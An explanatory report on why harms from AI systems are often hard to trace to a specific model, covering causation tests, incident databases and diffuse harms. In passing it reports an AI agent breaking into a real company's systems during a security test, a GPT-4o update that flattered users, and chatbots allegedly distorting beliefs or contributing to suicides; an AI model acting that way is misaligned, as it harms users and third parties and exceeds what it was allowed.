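# When harms from AI systems cannot be traced back to a specific model

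## What does it mean to trace a harm to an AI model?

Tracing a harm to an AI model means identifying the specific trained model that contributed to an injury or loss. Courts do this to decide who pays, regulators to decide whether to intervene, and engineers to find and fix the fault. Tracing is sometimes easy because a company has a record of the conversation, the record shows which model was used, and nobody disputes what happened next, but often at least one of these conditions isn't met.

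In a hypothetical case, a stranger uses AI to copy a man's voice from clips on his social media accounts, then calls the man's retired grandmother. Pretending to be her grandson and in tears, the caller says he has caused a car accident and a lawyer needs $40,000 today to keep him out of jail. She sends the money, which is most of her savings. An investigator has the phone records, the bank transfer and forty seconds of the call recorded by an answering machine, and tries to use them to identify the software that copied the voice.

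The woman's case is invented but realistic. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice as one of four scenarios in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Some of their findings are relevant to her case.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A *model* is a particular version of a trained network that produces outputs. In the fraud, the model takes a sample of the grandson's voice and a typed sentence and returns speech. The *version* matters because developers retrain and adjust their models, sometimes without changing the product name, and the altered network may respond differently to the same request. An *AI system* is a deployed product that combines one or more models with instructions, tools, filters and an interface. In the fraud, the system might be a voice-cloning website with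 a sign-up page and a filter that blocks the voices of politicians.

The *developer* makes the model or the system, and the *deployer* puts it to use. These can be the same company or different ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which deployed its Bing chatbot on top of OpenAI's GPT-4. The voice-cloning website may likewise rent its model from another firm. The *user*, here the stranger who typed the words, is a third party.

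Investigators who confuse the model with the system may look for the cause of a harm in the wrong place. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began in May 2025 to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every use of the product. Such a change does not alter the trained network, so investigators would not have found the cause in the training data.

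### Six links from harm to flaw

To say that a given model caused the woman's loss, and to say why, the investigator has to establish six things:

1. A harm occurred: the money is gone, and she never meant to give it to a stranger.
2. AI was involved: software produced the voice, and not a gifted mimic.
3. The caller used a particular system: this website, say, and not a competitor's or a program on a home computer.
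4. A particular model version ran in that system on the day of the call.
5. That version's behaviour contributed to the harm: the voice helped to persuade her.
6. A known flaw explains the behaviour.

Tracing can fail at any of these points. The woman's bank statement shows that she was harmed, but other people never learn that anything has happened to them. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects may get the same letter as every other rejected applicant. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) points out that opaque systems can keep people from realising that there was a harm, as well as from showing a causal link to it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that developers and deployers may also be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so discovery depends entirely on reports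 from the people affected.

Even if the investigator finds the website, its operator may have replaced the model since the call. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) takes as its worst case a claimant who has to examine how the AI system works and what state it was in at the time of the accident. An outsider usually has neither piece of information. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A company may know exactly which trained parameters were running but keep that information private, which makes it unavailable. If the company's logs recorded too little, or someone destroyed them, the information is unattainable and no court order can recover it. The paper also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud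 partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the offending components entered the decision process, let alone in what form they ran on a given day.

Good records do not guarantee an explanation either. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and agree with them too much. OpenAI had trained the model itself and knew the version and the release date. But Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious to the company, which could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial on its own, had together produced the behavior.

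The fraud raises a different problem because the model may have no flaw to find. It copied a voice convincingly, which is what its developer built it to do. Paeth and colleagues encountered this problem when they reviewed a scheme for sorting incidents by technical cause. Malicious deepfakes do harm without any technical failing, so they don't fit naturally into the scheme. The investigator may have to look for the flaw in the system around the model (perhaps the website never checked whether the grandson had agreed to the copying) or conclude that somebody misused a tool that worked.

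The links can fail in any order. Several families have brought wrongful-death suits after relatives, often teenagers, confided in chatbots and then killed themselves. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the exchanges often ran to thousands of messages and that the suits allege the chatbots had inadequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. A chat log may identify the exact model while its part in the death remains in dispute. In the cloned-voice case, the woman can say with some confidence that she paid because she heard what sounded like her grandson, but nobody knows whose software made the voice. Investigators can also find the flaw before they identify the version, since the version running that afternoon hardly matters if the website has never asked for proof of consent.

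### Where an output came from, and what it did

The links therefore require two kinds of finding. *Source attribution* establishes which model or system produced a given output or action. *Causal attribution* establishes that the output or action brought about the harm. Neither finding establishes the other, and they rely on largely different evidence. To identify the source, the investigator studies the forty seconds of audio, the website's logs and the caller's payment records. To establish the cause, the investigator asks what the woman believed, what else the caller told her, and whether her bank tried to stop the transfer.

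Causal attribution involves two questions, which courts have long separated in cases about drugs and chemicals. *General causation* concerns whether a kind of thing can cause a kind of harm, and *specific causation* concerns whether it did so in a particular case. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a guide for American judges, illustrate the difference with smoking. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. That result helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it could not show that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, because some non-smokers get the disease too. Green and colleagues consider specific causation beyond the limits of epidemiology, but note that courts have built up a large body of precedent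 for using such figures in individual claims.

In the fraud, the general question is whether a cloned voice can induce people to hand over money, and the specific one is whether this voice induced this woman to do so. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between type causation, which concerns kinds of event, and token causation, which concerns single events (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). Doll and Hill's comparison sorted people by how much they smoked, and it worked without tying each death to a brand of cigarette. A finding about voice cloning in general might likewise need no model names, but a claim against one company needs at least one.

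### The but-for test

The usual legal test for specific causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. The cloned voice was a cause of the woman's loss if she would have kept her savings without it, but ordinarily not if she would have lost them regardless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in both criminal law and tort law, which deals with civil wrongs. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court instructed judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

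Nobody can carry out the instruction, because the woman received only one call, in one voice, and we can only guess what would have happened if she had received a different one. For this reason, Paeth and colleagues describe the link between an AI system and a harm as "inherently counterfactual" and say that what would have happened otherwise may be impossible to establish.

Courts faced this difficulty well before AI. In *Burrage v. United States* (January 2014), a dealer had sold heroin to a man named Banka, who died with heroin and three other drugs in his system. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, two medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death but could not say whether he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the dealer received a mandatory minimum sentence of 20 years. The U.S. Supreme Court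 read the statute more strictly and required proof that Banka would not have died but for the heroin. The experts knew which drugs he had taken and who had sold him the heroin, but not what would have happened without it.

With AI, we must also decide which one thing to change. If the caller had used his own voice, the story about the accident might still have worked from a stranger posing as the lawyer, since family-emergency frauds are older than voice cloning. If only the model version he used had been unavailable, he would probably have opened another website and made the same call an hour later. On a strict reading, voice cloning was then a cause of the loss and this particular version was not. The law does not always apply the test that strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when one sufficient cause preempts another that would have produced the same harm, courts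 attach liability to the one that operated. The strict reading is more informative for prevention, because it suggests that withdrawing that single version would not have reduced the woman's loss.

The but-for test also counts many things as causes. The Court in *Bostock* acknowledged that events often have several but-for causes, and those of the fraud include the clips that the grandson posted, the woman's failure to call him back and the bank's speed. Nguyen and colleagues taught their participants this with the example of a pensioner who loses his Social Security benefits to an identity thief. Had he died before retirement, there would have been nothing to steal, so his staying alive passes the but-for test, although nobody should blame him for it. The law therefore also requires *proximate cause*, which excludes connections that are too remote, accidental or unforeseeable. Under one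 branch of this requirement, a later person's deliberate wrongdoing can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm. In the fraud, the caller is that later person, acting between the company that made the software and the woman.

Whatever the tests show, the law can hold only a person or an organisation liable. Under current American tort doctrine, an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, however, 36 per cent of the mock jurors assigned some of the fault to the system itself when the form allowed it.

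### Learning from incidents

Besides supporting compensation, tracing a harm can help keep it from happening again. For that purpose, researchers have begun to collect *AI incidents*, events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Because an allegation is enough, editors can record a case before anyone has proved its cause, but causation still matters. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, discuss reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which might not qualify as an incident if the human guards would have imposed the same harms without the software.

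An incident database is a searchable collection of such cases, each with the reports that describe it. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened to the public in November 2020 and relies mainly on press coverage and other public documents.

The founders of the AI Incident Database followed the example of aviation, which keeps flight data and expert investigations of past accidents in a shared database so that others can learn from them. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, partly credits this practice for an 81-fold drop in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

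Air crash investigators, however, generally know which aircraft crashed. Someone investigating the cloned voice may never know which model produced it. The woman's bank could still learn, without identifying the software, that a pause before large transfers might have saved her. The company behind the model could learn much less, since it may not know that the call took place. How far AI can follow aviation's example depends on which failures prevent people from tracing a harm to a model, and on what they can still learn when that happens.

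## How often do incident records fail to name the model?

The AI Incident Database contains a real case much like the grandmother's. An anonymous caller used a synthetic copy of a man's voice to ask his parents in Canada for legal fees, and posed as his lawyer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites it as an incident in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known. Published estimates of how often names are missing range from about 9 per cent of incidents to almost half. Much of the difference comes from how people make the records and what they count.

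### How a case gets into the database

Anyone can submit a *report*, usually a news article, through a form on the database's website. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event. If it does, the editor opens an *incident*, a short numbered summary to which later reports of the same event are attached. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across.

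Editors of the AI Incident Database don't investigate the events themselves. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs them to accept a case if a source establishes that AI was involved and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. The source does not have to identify the model. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" unless a company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding. Two fields in each record are likewise labelled "alleged developer" and "alleged deployer", and another lists the systems involved, such as ChatGPT.

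The database defines a deployer broadly, as anyone who selected, operated or intentionally used the system. A fraudster who uses a voice-cloning website therefore counts as a deployer, although the law would usually call him a user. This makes it harder for researchers to tell which companies were involved. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found one incident in which the database listed both Meta and the hackers who had exploited Meta's system as deployers. They had a language model work out the companies' roles again from the underlying articles for 9,001 incidents from three databases, and had a second model repeat the work on a tenth of them. Agreement between the two models was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system (1 is perfect agreement), but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it.

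The best-known alternative to the AI Incident Database is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which depends much less on human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups the world's news articles into events, and language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. Other models write the summaries. The OECD does not verify the articles. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 1,460. The monitor's total is larger partly because it collects articles about an event for four days, and a story published later may be entered as a separate incident. In both collections, a tool's name usually appears only if a journalist identified it and published it.

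### Placeholder names

When the sources did not name a developer, editors often entered a placeholder. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown large language model developer* page lists four incidents. In one, a scammer posing as the actor Martin Henderson took NZ$375,000 from a woman over two years, reportedly with the help of AI-generated voice messages. The entry lists three unknown developers, one each for the language model, the voice-cloning technology and the deepfake technology.

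Another of the four incidents concerns a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government for $439,000. Academics found that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and refunded part of the fee. Deloitte presumably knew which tool its staff had used, so "unknown" here means that the editors did not have that information. The Henderson case has the same label, though the victim herself may have had no means of finding out.

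A placeholder also makes a record look more complete than it is. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database's main fields, including the alleged deployer, as reliably filled in nearly all records, but a filled field may not name anyone. On the database's *Unknown actor* page, for example, the deployer is whoever produced an apparently AI-generated photo of a burning truck that brought out firefighters in Manila.

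Counting placeholders is a poor way to measure the problem because editors have worded them in many ways, and a search for one label misses the others. The entries linked from the AI Incident Database's *Unknown large language model* page include "unknown" developers, an "unnamed large language model developer", the plural of that label, and "unnamed generative AI companies".

Since October 2026 the database has discouraged labeling names as "unknown". Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter a role that the sources support, such as "scammers" or "generative AI developers", or to leave the name out. They also forbid guessing that a leading company made the tool just because its products are common. They make cleaning up the old "unknown" labels a high priority, so the number of these labels should fall over the next few years even if nobody traces another case.

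### The cases with nobody named

In the most detailed study of the missing names, Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and checked whether each incident's developer and deployer fields contained a real name. The developer and deployer were both named in 71.5 per cent of incidents, and in almost 45 per cent they were the same organisation. Neither was named in 9.4 per cent, or about 90 incidents.

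Deepfakes featured in 80 per cent of these 90 or so incidents, and people had shared most of the deepfakes anonymously on social media. Richards and colleagues argue that the platforms help to hide the source, because a user can post a deepfake under a false name without declaring where it came from. Developers were also more likely to be unidentifiable when a system harmed people who had not chosen to use it, as can happen to job applicants. This was the case in 32 per cent of such incidents.

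The study then looked at what happened after an incident. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged some reports as *responses*, meaning public, official statements by the developer or deployer. The tag was on 163 reports, which belonged to 48 incidents. When Richards and colleagues read them, they found that 97 per cent did not fit the definition. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place and 163 in another, but only 163 is consistent with the 97 per cent.)

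The five statements contained little that another developer could use. They covered Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its release; a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre; and Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

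Most of the other tagged reports contained reactions from victims, parents, officials and legislators, or a company's answers to a journalist or regulator. Some companies used those answers to shift the blame. For example, after a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

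Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29 per cent of those with a tagged response, about three times their share of the database. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 33 per cent of those with a tagged response, compared with 45 per cent of the database. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable company does not make a response more likely, and that the lack of anyone to hold responsible may have prompted other people to act.

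The main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. The police investigation stalled because nobody could produce the images or the software used to make them. Those who responded in other ways didn't need to know which model had made the pictures. Parents organised meetings and demanded that the school teach students about AI misuse. A 14-year-old student started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

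By contrast, Richards and colleagues found no response from the large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language models. Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation.

The Westfield case supports the conclusion better than the percentages do. The 29 per cent figure represents only 14 of 48 incidents. The response tag was also meant for companies' reactions. Where no company is known, editors can only tag other people's reactions, so the high share of "responses" in those cases partly reflects a broader use of the tag. The number of reports per incident also depends on contributors' effort. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped when new articles added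 nothing or when they ran out of time. The study does establish that a named company often gives no formal answer that the database can record, and that legislators sometimes act on cases in which nobody has been named.

### Why another count comes to almost half

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same database's incidents by type and severity, gives a much higher figure. An older page of the tracker lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

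| Source | What has to be missing | Incidents covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Both developer and deployer | 962, to March 2025 | 9.4% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Developer | Since 2015, end date not given | Almost half |
| Booth | Developer | Since 2023, published January 2026 | More than a third |

The 9.4 per cent figure leaves out the many cases in which the user of an AI tool is known but the tool is not. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI developer* page includes an Australian barrister who filed submissions in a murder case with invented quotations and citations, apparently generated by AI. The barrister is named as the deployer, so the incident would not be among the 9.4 per cent, but it would count towards the MIT figure. Counting unknown developers is more useful than counting unknown deployers for the question of which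 model was responsible, because a named barrister could have used any of a dozen chatbots.

The difference in definition does not fully explain the gap. If both parties were known in 71.5 per cent of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, the developer was unknown in at most 28.5 per cent, well short of half. Some of the remaining gap may come from how people treat vague labels, since one researcher may accept "deepfake technology developers" as an identified party and another may not. The method of classification could also matter, because Richards and colleagues used fields that editors had filled in, while the tracker uses language models to read the reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the project now covers 1,600 incidents, and its staff have spot-checked the results but not yet validated them systematically.

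The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The developer is hardest to name in these cases. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reporters mention the platform's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the scam. When such a record doesn't name a developer, the reason may be only that no reporter asked. It is safest to say that a large minority of recent records don't name the developer, and to treat "almost half" as a rough figure from one method.

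### Four problems for editors

Even if every field contained a name, editors would still have to decide what counts as one incident and what caused it. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, reviewed more than 750 incidents and describe four recurring problems. The false fraud accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involve all four to some degree.

An incident record needs a date, but the Dutch scandal has no clear beginning or end. The authorities took many children into foster care, and families suffered severe financial burdens that lasted well beyond any single decision. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date, because their operators keep changing the material while journalists describe it as one operation. Identifying the model is also harder in a long incident, which is likely to involve several versions that may each have failed in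 a different way.

The Dutch case could be counted as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. Popular chatbots and translation programs make counting harder, since a small error rate can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. For repeated events, the database uses the term *variant*, meaning a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. But editors can apply that definition only if they know the system. When the system in either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser link that marks the two as related. Two families who lose money to the same voice-cloning program will therefore probably appear as two related scams, with no record that a single product was behind both.

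Some harms to society are spread so thinly that no individual can be shown to have suffered one. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, although more polarised politics may harm everyone. The Dutch scandal, which brought down the government, was easier to record because it had identifiable victims. In 2024 the database included society-wide cases. The 2026 guide is stricter. If a source offers only a statistical disparity and no identifiable events, editors should file it as an *issue*, the category for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

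A developer may be withholding some facts about an incident, while others may be permanently missing even from its own records. Paeth and colleagues point out that customers may modify a system after buying it or connect it to other systems, so the developer may not know what was running either. They expect some information to be missing even if the law requires companies to report.

Paeth and colleagues recommend that editors record how sure they are rather than wait for certainty. One of the database's classification schemes, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, already does this. It describes what a system was for, what technique it used and what technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark each of these as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and give their reasons. In the Dutch case, an annotator might mark the use of an algorithm as known and a particular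 fault in its design as potential. If an inquiry later published the design, another expert could change the second label to "known". When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 incidents.

These labels let engineers learn from a case before anyone has settled its cause. They can search for every incident in which a given fault was at least possible, then check whether their own system has it. However, someone who adds up the entries may mistake a "potential" cause for evidence. Counting the two labels separately avoids this, but the expert's guess still depends on press reports, which often contain very little detail about the technology.

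### What the counts leave out

These percentages are shares of published cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. A shocking chatbot reply in English passes these filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be noticed. The operator may also replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

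Companies could fill some of the gaps but rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers can collect full data about their own systems but have little incentive to share it.

The filters probably make tracing look easier than it is, because harms that nobody recognises as involving AI are not recorded at all. Press attention can have the opposite effect, since deepfakes of celebrities make good stories and usually come without a named tool. The true share of untraceable harms could therefore differ a good deal from any of the published figures. A share of entries also can't be read as a share of victims, because one entry may describe a single person and another hundreds. Changes in the totals over time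 need statistical correction before they can be used to assess risk.

The 71.5 per cent of incidents in which both parties are known count as identified, but their records name a company, or sometimes an individual, and not necessarily a model. Forty-one of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined were Tesla crashes. The manufacturer is obvious in each, but Paeth and colleagues observe that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another. A product name may not identify the model either. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

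The counts above don't show how often an entry identifies the exact version of a model, though some entries do identify it. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page includes a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test because the company's web address matched that of a fictional target. Anthropic was running the test with a partner, so it already knew which model it had used.

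## Which AI failures cause diffuse, delayed or deniable harm?

The July 2026 break-in was easy to trace because the damage was immediate, fell on one identifiable company and came from Anthropic's own test. Tracing becomes harder when any of these conditions is missing. A *diffuse harm* consists of many small effects that can be seen across a population but not proven in any one person. A *delayed harm* appears after the company has changed the model or deleted the records. A *deniable harm* comes from someone who can hide the source or credibly dispute it. The grandmother's cloned-voice call was deniable, although she knew exactly what she had lost. A harm can be of more than one kind.

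### Extra cases that nobody can pick out

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot for a year and that 13 in every 100,000 of them have a psychotic episode, compared with 10 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use it. Of the 1,300 cases among users, about 1,000 would have happened anyway. The chatbot caused the other 300 or so, but nobody can tell from the patients' symptoms which ones those are. Even if the company kept every conversation and knows which version each patient used, tracing fails at the fifth link, which is showing that the model's behaviour contributed to a particular person's harm.

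Epidemiologists summarise such a comparison as a *relative risk* (RR), the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Here it is 13/10, or 1.3. The probability that an exposed person's illness was due to the exposure is then:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.3 − 1) / 1.3 ≈ 0.23

The formula divides the extra cases by all the cases among exposed people. Here that is 300 out of 1,300, so each patient has about a 23 per cent chance of being one of the extra cases. For Doll and Hill's smokers, whose relative risk was about 10, it gives 90 per cent.

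Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes the resulting rule of thumb that a relative risk above 2 indicates causation, because the formula then gives a probability above 50 per cent. The paper also mentions a stricter proposal that, because any relative risk is an estimate, the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval should exceed 2 as well. On the figures above, all 1,300 patients would fail both tests, including the 300 whom the chatbot made ill.

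The formula is exact only under conditions that may not hold for a chatbot. One is that users and non-users are alike in every other way that affects their risk. If people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots more often, the comparison counts illnesses that would have happened anyway as caused by the chatbot. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Suppose the users' risk without the chatbot would have been 12 per 100,000 rather than 10. Only 100 of their cases are then extra, and the probability falls to 8 per cent. A difference of 2 in 100,000 is hard to detect, yet it cuts the probability by two thirds. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the mathematical reason. The correction for confounding divides by the share of people who were both exposed and harmed, which is tiny when the harm is rare.

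We must also assume that the chatbot never protects anyone, though some users may have talked through a crisis with it and recovered. If it caused 500 cases and prevented 200, the totals would be the same as if it had caused 300 and prevented none, but it would have caused 38 per cent of the illnesses among its users.

| Assumption about the 1,300 cases | Caused by the chatbot | Probability for one patient |
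|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users are alike, and the chatbot protects nobody | 300 | 23% |
| Users' risk without the chatbot would have been 12 per 100,000 | 100 | 8% |
| The chatbot also prevented 200 cases | 500 | 38% |

If there is no confounding but the chatbot may have protected some people, the formula gives only a minimum. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) also gives a maximum, which is 100 per cent for a harm as rare as this one. The totals alone can't rule out even the implausible scenario in which the chatbot prevented all 1,000 of the original cases and caused 1,300 new ones. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) concludes that scientific evidence about populations can at best give a range for an individual. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't prove either the patient's case or the company's.

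The calculation also leaves out harms that the chatbot only brings forward. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts treat hastening a harm as causing it. If a chatbot triggers a breakdown in March that would otherwise have come in November, the year's total stays the same and the formula attributes nothing to the chatbot.

Finally, the patient has to be typical of the people in the study. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, recommends weighing the calculated probability alongside the other evidence. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged a delusion for weeks could raise the probability for a patient well above 23 per cent, while medical records showing that the delusion began before the patient opened an account would lower it.

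### What OpenAI's figures measure

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT was also 0.15 per cent.

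Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. With that many users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 people a week showing possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million showing signs of suicidal planning. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, most of the reported figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

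Even a perfect count would measure how many users were ill or suicidal, not whether ChatGPT was the cause. About a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT each week, and many of those people would have been ill or suicidal without it. The formula also needs the risk among similar people who don't use the product, which OpenAI did not publish. The company did report that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the number of replies that broke its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65 per cent. That is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether fewer users became ill.

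Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use OpenAI's figures as an example of a *standing condition*, a continuing, low-level harm across many people with no clear start or end and no single event. (They also apply the 0.07 per cent figure to suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.) They tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases and found that they could not answer the but-for test for any single conversation. Reporting rules written for separate events are hard to apply to such a harm, and researchers and courts have had similar difficulty with social media feeds and teenagers' mental health.

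Gomez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the AI distorts a person's beliefs or takes over their decisions. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI defined their categories differently, so their figures can't be combined or used to judge which company's product is safer.

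### The same mistake at every firm

A job applicant faces a different kind of diffuse harm if many employers use the same screening model, or models that make the same mistakes. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and look at the same application, all five reject one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice anything unusual in its own records.

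The applicant will find it hard to trace the harm even if she learns which product the employers used. If one of the five had chosen a better model, she would still have had four rejections, and the fifth employer might still have hired someone else. She also sees five separate decisions, with no indication that they share a source. Someone would have to compare results across employers to see the pattern, and employers have little reason to share them.

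*Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that the employers can be worse off too. Even if a shared algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own method, the firms may make worse hires overall when they all adopt it. With separate methods, one firm can hire a good candidate whom another overlooks.

Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If there are three wrong answers to choose from, two models picking one at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study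 included a CV-screening task, but it tested models and not real employers, so it doesn't show how many applicants have been kept out of work by shared errors.

### Harm from systems that interact

Some harms come from the way several systems react to each other, without any one model being faulty. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs involved followed fixed trading rules and were not AI in today's sense, but the authorities studied the event in unusual detail.

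According to a joint account published in September 2010 by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds.

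Each program did roughly what its owner had told it to do, so the sixth link in the chain, a known flaw that explains the behaviour, is missing. A selling program like this might have done little damage on a calmer day. Regulators had detailed, timestamped trading records, but people still disagreed about the cause. In 2015 US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao and alleged that he had contributed to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) concluded that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. These accounts are compatible, because an event can have several but-for causes, but none of them identifies one program whose repair would rule out another crash.

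AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate with each other could produce similar feedback. Harm can also arise in more ordinary ways, from how organisations integrate AI and from failures of human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed AI incidents and warned that measures aimed only at models could fail to address these harms.

### Harm that appears after the model has changed

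Delay mainly breaks the fourth link, which version was running, because a product can change quickly under the same name. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated tests rated the new GPT-5 as meeting its guidelines 92 per cent of the time on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5, released on 15 August. Someone who became ill in August and went to a lawyer in November could not find out how the earlier version behaved by testing the current one.

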